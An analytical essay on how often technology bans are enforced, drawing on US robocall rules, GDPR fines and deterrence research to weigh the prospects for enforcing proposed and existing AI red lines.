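# How often technology bans are enforced, and what that implies for AI red lines

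## What counts as a ban, and what counts as enforcing it

Governments regulate most technologies by licensing, inspecting or taxing them, or by requiring reasonable care. Occasionally they ban something outright. The United States has prohibited most prerecorded phone calls without consent since the 1990s, and the European Union prohibits most handling of data about people's health or religion. Since 2025 the EU has also prohibited a short list of uses of artificial intelligence, and scientists and campaigners want governments to agree on "red lines" for AI worldwide. Most of the evidence on what happens after a government adopts such a ban comes from older bans. Using that evidence requires being clear about what counts as a ban and what counts as enforcing one.

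### Bright lines and standards

A bright-line ban is a legal rule that forbids a defined act, apart from listed exceptions, without weighing costs and benefits case by case. A standard is a legal test, such as "reasonable" or "fair", whose meaning a regulator or court decides in each case, after the act. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because speed is the only fact that matters, and drivers know the limit in advance. A law against driving faster than is reasonable is a standard, because a judge has to decide what speed was reasonable in the driving conditions.

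The ban on robocalls (automated calls that play an artificial or recorded voice) is a good example of a rule. Congress passed it in 1991, and it is now in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*. It prohibits calling a home with such a voice "without the prior express consent of the called party", and a parallel clause covers mobile phones. An investigator needs to establish whether the voice was artificial or recorded and whether the person had agreed, but not how useful the product was.

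By comparison, Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) requires organisations to process personal data "fairly" but does not define the word. Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, point out that in practice people presume processing to be fair if it follows the regulation's procedures. They think fairness should also cover outcomes, and one of their examples is a shop that charges more for umbrellas when it rains. Such a shop could follow every procedure and still not know whether it had breached Article 5. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concedes in *A guide to the data protection principles* that the principles "don't give hard and fast rules", yet breaching them can bring the law's heaviest penalty, a fine of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is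 higher.

Most real bans are less clear-cut than their opening words suggest. The robocall ban exempts emergencies. It also lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, exempt whole classes of commercial calls that carry no advertising and do not harm privacy, so the rule contains a standard that takes judgment to apply. The meaning of "consent" is also disputed. The FCC's regulations require written consent for telemarketing calls, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control of TX* (2026) that spoken consent is enough. It found that a customer who had put his mobile number on a pest-control contract had consented to recorded calls about renewal inspections. As a result, 35 years after Congress wrote the ban, a company in Texas faces a different consent requirement from the one in the FCC's regulations.

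Article 9 of the GDPR is a starker example. It prohibits the processing of data on ethnic origin, political opinions, health and several other subjects, then lists ten exceptions. Explicit consent is a fairly clear exception, but "substantial public interest" is vague, so a firm that relies on it has to argue about what it covers, as it would under a standard.

Korobkin therefore treats rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum. Exceptions make a rule more complicated, but they move it toward a standard only if people can't work out in advance whether they apply. He adds that a rule which officials enforce rarely or randomly has in effect become a standard. For measuring enforcement, it is safer to classify a ban by its wording and record separately how often it is enforced. Korobkin's description may fit how a rarely enforced law looks to a driver, but if such laws no longer counted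 as bans, every remaining ban would be an enforced one by definition.

### From the breach to its end

A case can drop out at several stages after a breach. Somebody has to detect the breach, and an authority has to open a case and impose a sanction. A sanction here means a formal penalty or order against a named violator, such as a fine, a conviction, a prohibition order or a market withdrawal. The violator then has to pay any fine. The conduct also has to stop, which may happen earlier, later or not at all.

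One American case went through most of the stages of enforcement. In January 2024 Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the coming primary. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), the commission proposed a $6 million fine in May, imposed it on September 30 and referred the unpaid fine to the Justice Department on December 3. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, though Kramer also lacked the voters' consent. It was the only fine the FCC imposed under the robocall and caller-ID provisions in 2024, and the government collected nothing under them that year.

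Kramer could leave the fine unpaid because an FCC fine does not bind anyone until the Justice Department wins a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains the June 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court held this. The recipient may pay and appeal, or do nothing and wait for a lawsuit. The department has five years to sue and may never do so, and no interest accrues in the meantime.

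An invented example shows how much the stages matter together. Suppose 10,000 firms each run one unlawful robocall campaign in a year and earn $50,000 from it, and the authority sets every fine at $5 million.

| Stage | Campaigns remaining | Share of previous stage | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 10,000 | | 100% |
| Detection | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Case opened | 100 | 5% | 1% |
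| Sanction | 20 | 20% | 0.2% |
| Payment | 4 | 20% | 0.04% |

Although the authority can announce $100 million in fines, a firm considering a campaign has only a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004 chance, or one in 2,500, of ever paying. Its average cost is 0.0004 × $5 million = $2,000, against $50,000 of profit. To make the average cost equal the profit by raising the fine alone, the authority would have to charge $125 million. Hardly any robocaller could pay that, so the share of fines paid would presumably fall. Opening a case on every detected campaign would do more, but would still raise the average cost to only $40,000.

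Now suppose that 30 of the 100 firms under investigation stop calling, including 12 of the firms that were fined and 18 that received only a warning letter. Letters would then have ended more campaigns than fines did, but a count of sanctions would not include them. The other 9,970 campaigns would continue.

### How often, how quickly, against whom

The usual measure of how often authorities enforce a ban is the sanction rate, the share of an authority's cases that end in a sanction. The rate means little without the authority's definition of a case. In the invented example, it is 20% if a case is an investigation and 1% if a case is any detected campaign. A second measure is the collection rate, the share of imposed fines, by value, that violators pay, which is also 20% in the example.

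Speed is the time to first sanction, counted from the day a ban applies. The EU's bans on AI practices applied from 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). Counting from August would make enforcement look six months faster. If a ban has not yet led to a sanction, the time elapsed so far is only a minimum.

It also matters who the violators were, especially whether they were large or small, and domestic or foreign. By the end of 2024 the FCC had referred ten unpaid robocall and caller-ID fines to the Justice Department, mostly against individuals and little-known companies. By contrast, AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint paid a total of about $196 million in fines over customers' location data, then fought the fines in court. They told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its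 principal regulator", according to the Congressional Research Service. The referrals cover only unpaid fines, so they can't be used to calculate a collection rate. Still, using the same weak procedure, the FCC collected money much more readily from firms that had a continuing relationship with it to protect than from people who had none.

None of these measures shows directly whether a ban binds, meaning that it changes what regulated parties do, either through sanctions or because they comply in advance. The ban in the invented example is enforced, with twenty fines a year, but hardly binds. A ban can also bind without being enforced, as when a company's lawyers remove a feature before launch and no authority hears of it. And a ban can bind some groups but not others. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keeps a Do Not Call Registry of numbers that most telemarketers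 may not call. The registry held more than 258 million numbers at the end of fiscal 2025, and the FTC received more than 2.6 million complaints that year, mostly about robocalls rather than live callers. Perhaps companies that employ live callers respect the registry while robocallers ignore it. But robocalls are also far cheaper to make, so the mix of complaints is not enough to show this.

### What the counts leave out

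Ideally, an enforcement rate would be sanctions divided by breaches, but nobody knows the total number of breaches because official counts omit those that go undetected. Complaints are commonly used instead, but they are a poor substitute. The FCC recorded 73,028 complaints about Do Not Call violations in 2024, while the FTC recorded about 35 times as many in fiscal 2025. The two periods overlap only partly, but the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that people take their complaints to the FTC. A sanction rate per complaint would differ by a similar factor depending on which agency's count was used. The FCC also warns that it may count one complaint up to three times, under different subsections.

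The share of breaches that stays hidden also varies from ban to ban. People notice an unwanted phone call, but they usually don't know when a company copies their photograph into a face-recognition database. A difference in case numbers between the two bans would therefore partly reflect how visible the breaches are.

A ban that produces few cases, such as five sanctions a year, may be widely obeyed, or it may be widely broken and rarely enforced. A rise in cases is also ambiguous, since it may reflect more breaches or better detection. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires evidence from outside the enforcement files, such as measurements of the banned conduct or records of products that firms withdrew.

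### The four fields and their enforcers

The EU's main data protection law is the GDPR, which national data protection authorities enforce. They can fine companies and order them to stop using data. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European base usually leads. For many large American technology firms, that is the Irish authority.

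Consumer law uses both legal forms. The FTC enforces a standard against "unfair or deceptive" practices and specific prohibitions, such as the one on telemarketing calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. State attorneys general also bring cases, and in Europe national consumer authorities enforce the law.

Telecommunications regulators control access to the network, which gives them a means of enforcement that the others mostly lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* notes that the FCC has issued fines, revoked providers' certifications and disconnected non-compliant voice providers from the US telephone network. Private individuals can also sue, and the U.S. Code entitles them to at least $500 for each unlawful robocall. A court may triple the award if the breach was wilful. The pest-control case began as such a suit, and the FCC's count of its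 own fines does not include these suits.

Export-control law forbids companies from sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries or buyers without a licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers most of the rules for commercial technology, and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful breaches. How clear a line such a ban draws depends a good deal on how freely officials grant licences.

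### AI red lines: uses, behaviours, capabilities

An AI red line is a bright-line ban, proposed or in force, on a use, behaviour or capability of AI systems. The phrase became common with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed. The call launched in September 2025 and urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site.

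Red lines on uses restrict what people may do with AI. The EU's AI Act is an example. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the Act prohibits practices and leaves the technology itself lawful. Most of its enforcers are national market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the EU market and can penalise breaches. Bans of this kind most resemble older technology bans, with penalties imposed after a violation.

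Red lines on behaviours restrict what a system may do, regardless of who asks. Examples in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of an expert council, include copying itself autonomously and breaking into computers. Russell and his colleagues want such lines to be clear, obviously justified and universal, but they admit that some of their own examples fall short. Whether a system has given advice on weapons of mass destruction, for instance, depends on what the user already knew. The OECD post would require developers to prove before release that a system will not cross the line, though its answer to whether developers of current large language models could do so is "probably they cannot". Taken literally, such a rule would keep today's chatbots off the market regardless of anything they had done. Regulators would look for releases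 without proof, which are much easier to detect than the behaviour itself.

A capability red line limits what a model can do or how developers build it, rather than how someone uses it. A cap on the computing power used in training would be one example. Governments came near the idea at the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 countries and the EU undertook to identify risk thresholds for frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Developers were not to cross the thresholds without effective mitigation, and the word "effective" turns the commitment back into a standard. Breaches are also harder to detect than robocalls, because a developer can exceed a capability limit inside its own data centre before any customer or victim can complain. An authority would therefore depend on the developer's own tests or on inspectors with access. The EU's AI Act offers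 little help at that stage, because it excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service.

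## What theory predicts about when a ban is obeyed

The standard economic account of obedience to law dates from 1968, when Gary Becker of the University of Chicago published an essay that he later reprinted in a book. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break a law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else. He meant this to cover white-collar offences and traffic violations as well as robbery. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the model comes down to one comparison. The firm breaks a ban if

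G > p × F

where G is the extra profit from the banned practice compared with the best lawful alternative, p is the probability of a sanction, and F is what the sanction costs the firm.

### A fine of 7% of turnover

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for its banned practices. Suppose a company with a turnover of €1 billion could earn an extra €5 million a year from one of them, and that an authority would fine it the full €70 million. If the chance of a sanction is 1%, the expected fine is €700,000, so the practice is still profitable. If the chance is 30%, the expected fine rises to €21 million, which is more than the company would gain. The company breaks even when the chance is about 7%.

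Now suppose the company is fined after four years and discounts future money at 10% a year, dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting. The delay reduces the present value of the fine and gives the company four years of profit. Suppose also that violators pay, on average, half of what they owe.

| Case | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 30% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine at once, paid in full | €0.7m | €21.0m | €5.0m |
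| Fine after four years, paid in full | €0.5m | €14.3m | €15.8m |
| Fine after four years, half paid | €0.2m | €7.2m | €15.8m |

With the delay, the practice is profitable even at a 30% chance of a sanction. Most of the change comes from the extra years of profit rather than the discount on the fine. If half the fines go unpaid, the chance of a sanction would have to reach about 66% to deter the company.

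The size of G matters as much as the size of the fine. If a lawful version of the product would earn €4.5 million a year, the ban costs the company only €500,000 a year. A 1% chance of a prompt €70 million fine is then enough to deter the company from breaking the ban.

Because the model multiplies p by F, a government can seemingly get the same deterrence more cheaply by raising fines and employing fewer inspectors. Becker notes that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries did roughly this, punishing harshly while catching few offenders. He suspects the reason was political pressure to keep spending on police low. But he mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. In that case p falls as F rises, and a very large maximum fine may deter less than its size suggests.

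### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have tested whether p or F matters more, mostly on individuals. Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in 2013 and again a few years later in *Deterrence*, where he concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled patrols at places with a lot of crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Longer sentences had weaker effects. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably when people turned 18 and faced adult courts. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that California's threat of 25 years or more in prison for a third serious offence cut arrests among people with two such convictions by about 20%, but that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth.

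Nagin notes that almost all the evidence on the certainty of punishment concerns the chance of arrest, rather than the later chances of prosecution, conviction and sentence. This does not show that an authority can detect breaches and leave out the penalty. An experiment on unpaid court fines suggests that the penalty matters, because debtors paid much more readily when they faced an imminent, fairly certain spell in jail, even a short one.

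There are two good reasons to doubt that the ranking carries over to companies. First, the US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs, summarising Nagin's 2013 review, says severe sentences deter weakly partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, but a large company has lawyers who know them. Second, in Becker's model, people respond more to certainty than to severity only if they like taking risks. A cautious company would fear a rare, ruinous fine more than frequent small ones with the same average cost.

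The direct evidence on companies is mixed. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, pooled studies of laws, inspections and penalties. Punitive sanctions tended to go with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a US Justice Department rating based on that review, classes these strategies as "Ineffective".

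That rating is harsher than the evidence warrants. The rating for punitive sanctions on companies rests on ten studies that compared firms at a single point in time. Regulators tend to penalise the worst offenders, so sanctions and violations can appear together even where sanctions deter. Nagin makes the same criticism of early research on prisons. The category is also very broad, ranging from price-fixing to unsafe workplaces. Rorie, Alper and two colleagues (2018), who had all worked on the original review, later used their own data in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* to show that pooling studies of so ambiguous a subject is problematic.

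Research on pollution is more encouraging. Shimshack (2019) reports, in written testimony for the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, that inspections and fines reduce pollution both at the plant inspected or fined and at others in the same jurisdiction. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine improved compliance much more than one more inspection, and that sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with the idea that only detection matters.

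Publicity can also be part of the penalty. From 2009, the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, issued press releases about violators whose penalties passed a cutoff. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used the cutoff to compare similar cases with and without a release, and estimated that one release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. Johnson thinks employers complied because they feared costly reactions from their workers. Publicity can't damage the reputation of a robocaller that nobody can identify.

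The pollution research suggests that both the chance of a sanction and its size matter. It is probably a better guide to how companies respond to a ban than research on burglars is, although it mostly covers large plants, and factories are easier to inspect than software.

### What a clear rule buys

Deterrence also depends on whether a firm can tell that it is breaking the law. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules usually cost more to write than standards, because officials have to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because firms have to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. Officials write a rule only once, but it saves firms and courts money each time they apply it, so rules cost less overall when the conduct is frequent.

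Suppose a rule costs €2 million to write and €1,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs €200,000 to write and €10,000 to apply. The rule saves €9,000 per use, so it recovers its extra €1.8 million after 200 uses. Each time a firm asks its lawyers for advice counts as a use, so a ban on a common sales practice would pass 200 quickly, but a limit that concerned only a handful of AI developers might not. Kaplow also argues that firms are more likely to obey rules because they can find out cheaply what rules require, an advantage that does not depend on how often a rule is used.

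The GDPR allows something close to a test because it combines a clear duty, to tell people a listed set of facts about how their personal data is used, with a vague one, to do so in accessible language. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) examined more than 585,000 privacy policies that over 75,000 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021. After the law took effect, disclosure rose by 50% to 80%, depending on the measure. Readability barely changed, and the two scores used to measure it moved in opposite directions. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the longer lists may themselves have made the policies harder to read, but the pattern fits Kaplow's argument.

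The usual objection to clear lines is that they invite conduct just short of them. A driver can go 64 in a 65 mph zone in thick fog, and chip makers have designed processors to sit just under an American export limit. A court applying a standard could treat such conduct as a breach.

The reply is that governments can redraw lines, and that moving a firm to just below one may already remove much of the harm. The strength of this reply depends on how quickly officials can act. If a firm needs six months to design around a limit and officials need a year to change it, the firm will be ahead of the rule for half of every cycle. Each revision also repeats the expense of writing a rule, which weakens Kaplow's case for rules wherever the technology changes quickly.

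### Why regulators hold back

The firm in Becker's model takes p as given, but officials decide which cases to bring, and they have reasons to avoid the most important ones, most obviously staff time. Suppose an authority has ten staff-years to spend. A contested case against a large company takes four staff-years and succeeds half the time, while a case against a small firm takes three months of staff time and succeeds nine times in ten. The authority can expect 36 sanctions if it brings only small cases, or 1.25 if it brings only large ones. If the legislature judges the authority by its number of sanctions, the authority will pursue small firms.

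When an authority loses in court, it has wasted staff time, and the ruling can narrow the law for every later case. A settlement avoids that risk and brings in money sooner, so an authority with an even chance of winning €70 million might sensibly accept €20 million. The large company's expected penalty is then well below the figure in the statute.

An authority's budget affects which duties it can enforce. Germany has separate data protection authorities in its 16 states, with different budgets. Ganglmair and his colleagues found that firms under better-funded authorities did not disclose more, but their privacy policies stayed more readable by one of two scores, and the results for the other score were weaker. A plausible explanation is that a poorly funded authority checks what is easy to prove, while a better-funded one can also check the rest.

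Enforcement also depends on politics. Shimshack and Ward (2002) summarise earlier research which found that regulators took fewer actions against steel mills that were more likely to close. Officials may be similarly reluctant to penalise a company that their government regards as a strategic asset. In testimony, Shimshack adds that local regulators can come to serve the firms they oversee, and that places competing for business may relax enforcement. Ireland could be tempted to do the same under the GDPR, since its authority leads the cases against many large technology firms.

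### Escalation and private lawsuits

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way for regulators to make better use of scarce staff. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of a licence. If the firm does respond, the regulator moves back down. They argue that most firms will cooperate at the base if they believe the regulator is able and willing to reach the top.

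Some evidence supports escalating penalties. American air-pollution regulators penalise serious and repeated violators more heavily. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models this system and estimates that ending the escalation would raise pollution damage by 164% if total fines stayed the same. Nobody has tested this estimate by actually ending the escalation. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) found that mixtures of measures reduced corporate offending more consistently than any single measure, and linked this to Braithwaite's approach. However, a mixture is not necessarily an escalating one, and 3ie, which assesses evaluation research, rates its confidence in the paper as low.

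Shimshack reads the pollution research as showing that voluntary programmes and advice can supplement inspections and fines but not replace them. If so, warning letters should achieve little when firms know that no fine will follow. But where firms believe the threat of punishment, a regulator may need to impose very few sanctions.

Private lawsuits can partly replace a passive regulator. Under the US robocall ban, 100,000 unlawful calls create a liability of at least $50 million, whatever the FCC does. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose different targets from regulators, because they earn more by suing large, solvent companies and face no political penalty for it. The suits under Illinois's biometric privacy law illustrate this. But victims can sue only if they know about the breach and can find the violator. Private suits can also weaken a ban, as the pest-control customer's case did when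 the court ruled that spoken consent is enough.

### Predictions to test

Together these arguments suggest four conditions under which a ban should bind most.

- Breaches are visible to victims, competitors or inspectors. If hidden practices stopped as readily as visible ones, this would be wrong.
- Violators are few and within reach, with assets, staff or a licence that the authority can act against. The prediction fails if anonymous or foreign violators comply as often as established domestic firms.
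- The enforcer has enough money and staff to fight contested cases. Authorities that apply the same law with different budgets offer the best comparison.
- The forgone gain is small, usually because a lawful substitute exists. Firms should give up marginal features quickly and resist longest over practices central to their business.

The conditions can conflict. An industry with three suppliers is easy to watch, but each supplier may matter so much to its government that officials hesitate to penalise it, and the profit at stake may be enormous. Robocalls are nearly the opposite case, because anyone can hear a breach but the violators are numerous, easy to replace and often hard to find.

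## Official counts: data protection and consumer law

Between 2018 and 2023, about 1.3% of the cases before Europe's data protection authorities ended in a fine, according to noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025). noyb is an Austrian campaign group that files privacy complaints on people's behalf and wants tougher enforcement. It calculated the figure from statistics that national authorities had given the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU body through which they coordinate. National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia, with France at 0.10% and Ireland at 0.26%. These rates cover the whole GDPR, both its vague standards and its bans.

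### What counts as a case

noyb added up the complaints each authority received and the investigations it opened on its own initiative, then divided the number of fines by that total. The Slovak authority's answers for the EDPB's *Report on the application of the GDPR under Article 97* (2023) list 3,242 complaints, 178 investigations of its own and 234 fines, and 234 ÷ 3,420 is indeed 6.84%. The fines were tiny, though. They came to €515,000 over six years, or about €2,200 each.

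A complaint is only an allegation. The person complaining may have misunderstood the law or the facts, or the company may put things right before anyone rules. In 2019, according to a National Law Review summary, the Dutch data protection authority received 27,854 complaints and completed 59 investigations. It found infringements in 24 of them, so more than half of the cases it thought worth investigating ended without a finding. It imposed four fines, equal to 0.01% of complaints but 6.8% of completed investigations. The second figure is almost exactly the rate that puts Slovakia at the top of noyb's ranking.

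The pattern held over a longer period. From 2019 to 2021, the Dutch authority received 72,358 complaints, opened 153 investigations and imposed 22 fines, according to a fact sheet by noyb (2023). That is roughly one fine for every 3,300 complaints and one for every seven investigations. Nearly all the complaints ended before an investigation began.

Authorities also disagree about what a complaint is. The GDPR does not define the word, and *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* (González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues, 2022) found that national authorities register and report complaints inconsistently. Slovak law requires a complaint to include a signature, the name of the organisation at fault and supporting evidence. The Netherlands has about three times as many people as Slovakia, but in 2019 its authority counted 57 times as many complaints. The Dutch figure probably includes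 many grievances that the Slovak authority would have sent back or never received, since Dutch companies are unlikely to have behaved that much worse.

Complaints and fines also don't match one to one. If 1,000 people make justified complaints about the same company and the authority fines it once, the rate of fines per complaint is 0.1%, even though the violator paid.

The count of fines is also an incomplete measure of enforcement. According to the EDPB's (2023) summary of national answers, Danish law leaves GDPR fines to the courts, and Slovenia lacked the national legislation it needed to impose any until 2023. Authorities can also impose sanctions other than fines. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and imposed 378 fines (2.5%), but it used its corrective powers, which cover orders and reprimands as well as fines, in 774 decisions. Reprimands carry no penalty, so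 Spain's sanction rate per complaint was somewhere between 2.5% and 5.1%, depending on how many of those decisions were only reprimands. This range can't be calculated for Slovakia because its authority keeps no statistics on corrective measures other than fines.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 64% of final decisions in cross-border cases from 2018 to 2022 were merely reprimands and that authorities had imposed only 28 fines, according to Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against ‘Big Tech’, says Irish association* (2023).

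noyb argues that this leniency is peculiar to data protection, and points out that Spain issued 3.7 million speeding tickets in the year of those 378 fines. The comparison is not a fair one. A speed camera has already measured the breach by the time anyone opens a case, and nobody counts the drivers who sped past no camera. Nor are privacy regulators alone in fining rarely, as the FCC's single robocall and caller-ID fine in 2024 showed.

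The rate of fines per complaint may soon fall because complaints are rising, even if enforcement doesn't change. The Law Society of Ireland's *'Unprecedented' caseload for data watchdog* (2026) reports that the Irish authority received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45% more than the year before, and concluded 11,734. The Law Society's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reports that an official of the authority attributed much of the rise to people using AI to draft complaints. If cases rise by 45% and the number of fines stays the same, the rate of fines per case falls by nearly a third.

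The 1.3% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often a complaint leads to a fine, but not of how often a breach does. Some complaints are unfounded, which makes enforcement look weaker than it is. Unreported breaches have the opposite effect, and they probably far outnumber unfounded complaints.

### Many small fines and a few enormous ones

The law firm CMS keeps a public database of GDPR fines. By 1 March 2026 it held 2,685 fines with complete details, worth about €6.11 billion (CMS, *Executive Summary*, 2026). The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, put the total at €7.1 billion in January. That total includes the United Kingdom, and its French figures include some fines under separate cookie rules.

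Much of the gap between the two totals comes from one court ruling. In 2021 Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million, and on 12 March 2026, nearly five years later, the country's Administrative Court annulled the fine. The court confirmed that Amazon had broken the law, but the authority had not assessed whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, or considered the full range of corrective measures (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). The authority must now decide again. The annulled fine made up about a tenth of DLA Piper's total. The annulment also explains why CMS's total grew by only €488 million in its latest year, although authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in new fines during 2025.

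Both databases miss fines that authorities keep confidential. The European Commission counted more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion in its 2024 review, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Two years later, the CMS database still held fewer than half that number, even including its incomplete entries. Most of the missing fines must be small, because the Commission's figures imply an average of about €630,000 per fine, against €2.28 million in the CMS database.

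Few fines are close to even the lower average, because a handful account for most of the money. The ten largest in CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026) add up to €4.21 billion, or 69% of the database's total. All ten were imposed on large technology companies, nine by Ireland and one, against Uber, by the Netherlands. By DLA Piper's count, which still included the Amazon fine, Ireland imposed €4.04 billion, or 57% of the European total.

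Spain ranks first by number of fines, having published 1,048 of the 2,685, or 39%. More than 80 of these were against a single telecommunications company. Many of the Spanish fines are small penalties on individuals and associations, often for pointing security cameras at places they aren't allowed to film. Small and large targets both get fined, but by different authorities. Spain's record fits the argument that an authority can impose more sanctions with the same staff by choosing easy cases, but Ireland's fits it less well.

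noyb's explanation for Ireland is that others forced its hand. By its own reckoning, its complaints led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines that European authorities imposed up to 2023, or almost 40%. Its two biggest cases against Meta produced nearly €1.6 billion of Irish fines, and both had to go to the EDPB, where the other national authorities could overrule the Irish one. Without those two cases, noyb writes, "there's not much left". That is an exaggeration. noyb's own average of €476 million a year implies an Irish total of about €2.9 billion over six years, which leaves some €1.3 billion. Still, more than half the money from Europe's most productive authority came from cases that a private group started and other regulators had to push along.

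Moving a case forward takes a lot of staff time. When national authorities can't agree and the EDPB has to settle the dispute, an average of 3.5 EDPB staff work on it for three months, in addition to the work the national authorities have already done. Most authorities told the EDPB that they lacked resources, but bigger budgets have not reliably led to more fines. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62% between 2020 and 2024, yet noyb saw no significant increase in fines. Slovakia's authority has the highest fine rate in Europe, even though its staff shrank from 49 to 43 between 2020 and 2023. It probably manages this because it almost never leads a case against a company that operates across borders.

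All of these totals count fines imposed, whether or not they have been paid. noyb puts the fines from its legal work at €2 billion and says that many remain uncollected because of pending appeals. DLA Piper notes that companies have successfully appealed fines in most countries. Calculating a collection rate would require payment figures, which neither law firm's totals include.

### How long complaints wait

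The first GDPR fines came within about seven months. The law applied from 25 May 2018, and the Slovak authority reported 19 fines for that calendar year. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also identifies a group of countries that had begun enforcement by the end of 2018, and compares their websites with those in countries that had not.

Ordinary complaints don't take very long either. The average time from receiving a complaint to closing it ranged from two months in Spain to 18 months in Romania among the 20 countries that gave the EDPB a figure. Ireland averaged five and a half months. Denmark's data protection authority reports an average of 69 days for 2024.

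noyb's own complaints have fared much worse. In May 2023, noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023) reported that authorities had not decided 85.9% of its more than 800 cases, and that more than 58% had waited over 18 months. Only 3.9% had ended in a legal ruling by an authority. In mid-2024 its pending cases in Ireland had been open for an average of just over three years, according to noyb's *DPC (Ireland)*, and those in Austria for two years and nine months, according to noyb's *DSB (Austria)*. The Austrian figure includes cases that were really waiting for an authority elsewhere.

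Part of the difference arises because the official averages cover only complaints that authorities have closed. If an authority closes 90 complaints in two months each and leaves ten difficult ones open for four years, its average is two months. noyb's cases are also unusual. It says it targets the biggest companies and practices that affect many people, and some of its cases are meant to settle disputed points of law. Its record is therefore a better guide than the official averages for a ban aimed at large technology companies, though it is a bad guide to what happens when someone complains about a neighbour's camera.

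Even simple cases against large companies can take years. In January 2019, noyb complained that YouTube had given a user only a fraction of the data it held about him. The law normally gives a company one month to provide all of it. The Austrian authority ordered YouTube to comply in August 2025, according to noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In December 2019, noyb complained about tracking cookies on the French website of *Vanity Fair*, and the French authority fined the publisher, Condé Nast, €750,000 almost six years later. At the 10% discount rate used in the earlier example, a €750,000 fine six years away costs a company about €423,000 today. noyb still had 460 cases pending at the end of 2025.

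### Do the bans fare better than the standards?

Three parts of the GDPR come closest to bright-line bans. Article 9 prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as health records, with the exceptions already described. Article 22 prohibits computers from making decisions without human involvement if the decisions have serious consequences for a person, such as being refused a contract. Articles 44 to 49 prohibit sending personal data outside the EU unless certain conditions are met. Article 22 also has exceptions, and the ban on transfers contains something close to a standard, because the data must receive protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

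Nobody seems to have worked out whether companies that break these bans are more likely to be fined than companies that breach the standards. CMS sorts fines into nine types of violation, none of which matches a ban. It has no category for unlawful transfers, so three of the largest fines for them are filed under broader headings. The fines on Meta and TikTok are under "insufficient legal basis for data processing", and the fine on Uber is under "non-compliance with general data processing principles".

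Judging by the raw counts, authorities seem to enforce the GDPR's standards most often. *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (Ruohonen and Hjerppe, 2020) covers 294 decisions published by September 2020. In these, authorities most often cited the articles on general principles, lawfulness and security. All three depend heavily on judgment, such as whether a company's security was "appropriate". The EDPB's 2023 summary names the same three as the basis for most fines. It lists sensitive data next, and transfers last in a long list.

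But we can infer little from this about a violator's risk of being fined. Almost every organisation has to keep personal data secure, while relatively few make important decisions entirely by computer. Suppose 50,000 firms have inadequate security and authorities fine 500 of them, while 1,000 firms break a ban and authorities fine 20. There would be 25 times as many fines for inadequate security, even though a firm that broke the ban was twice as likely to be fined.

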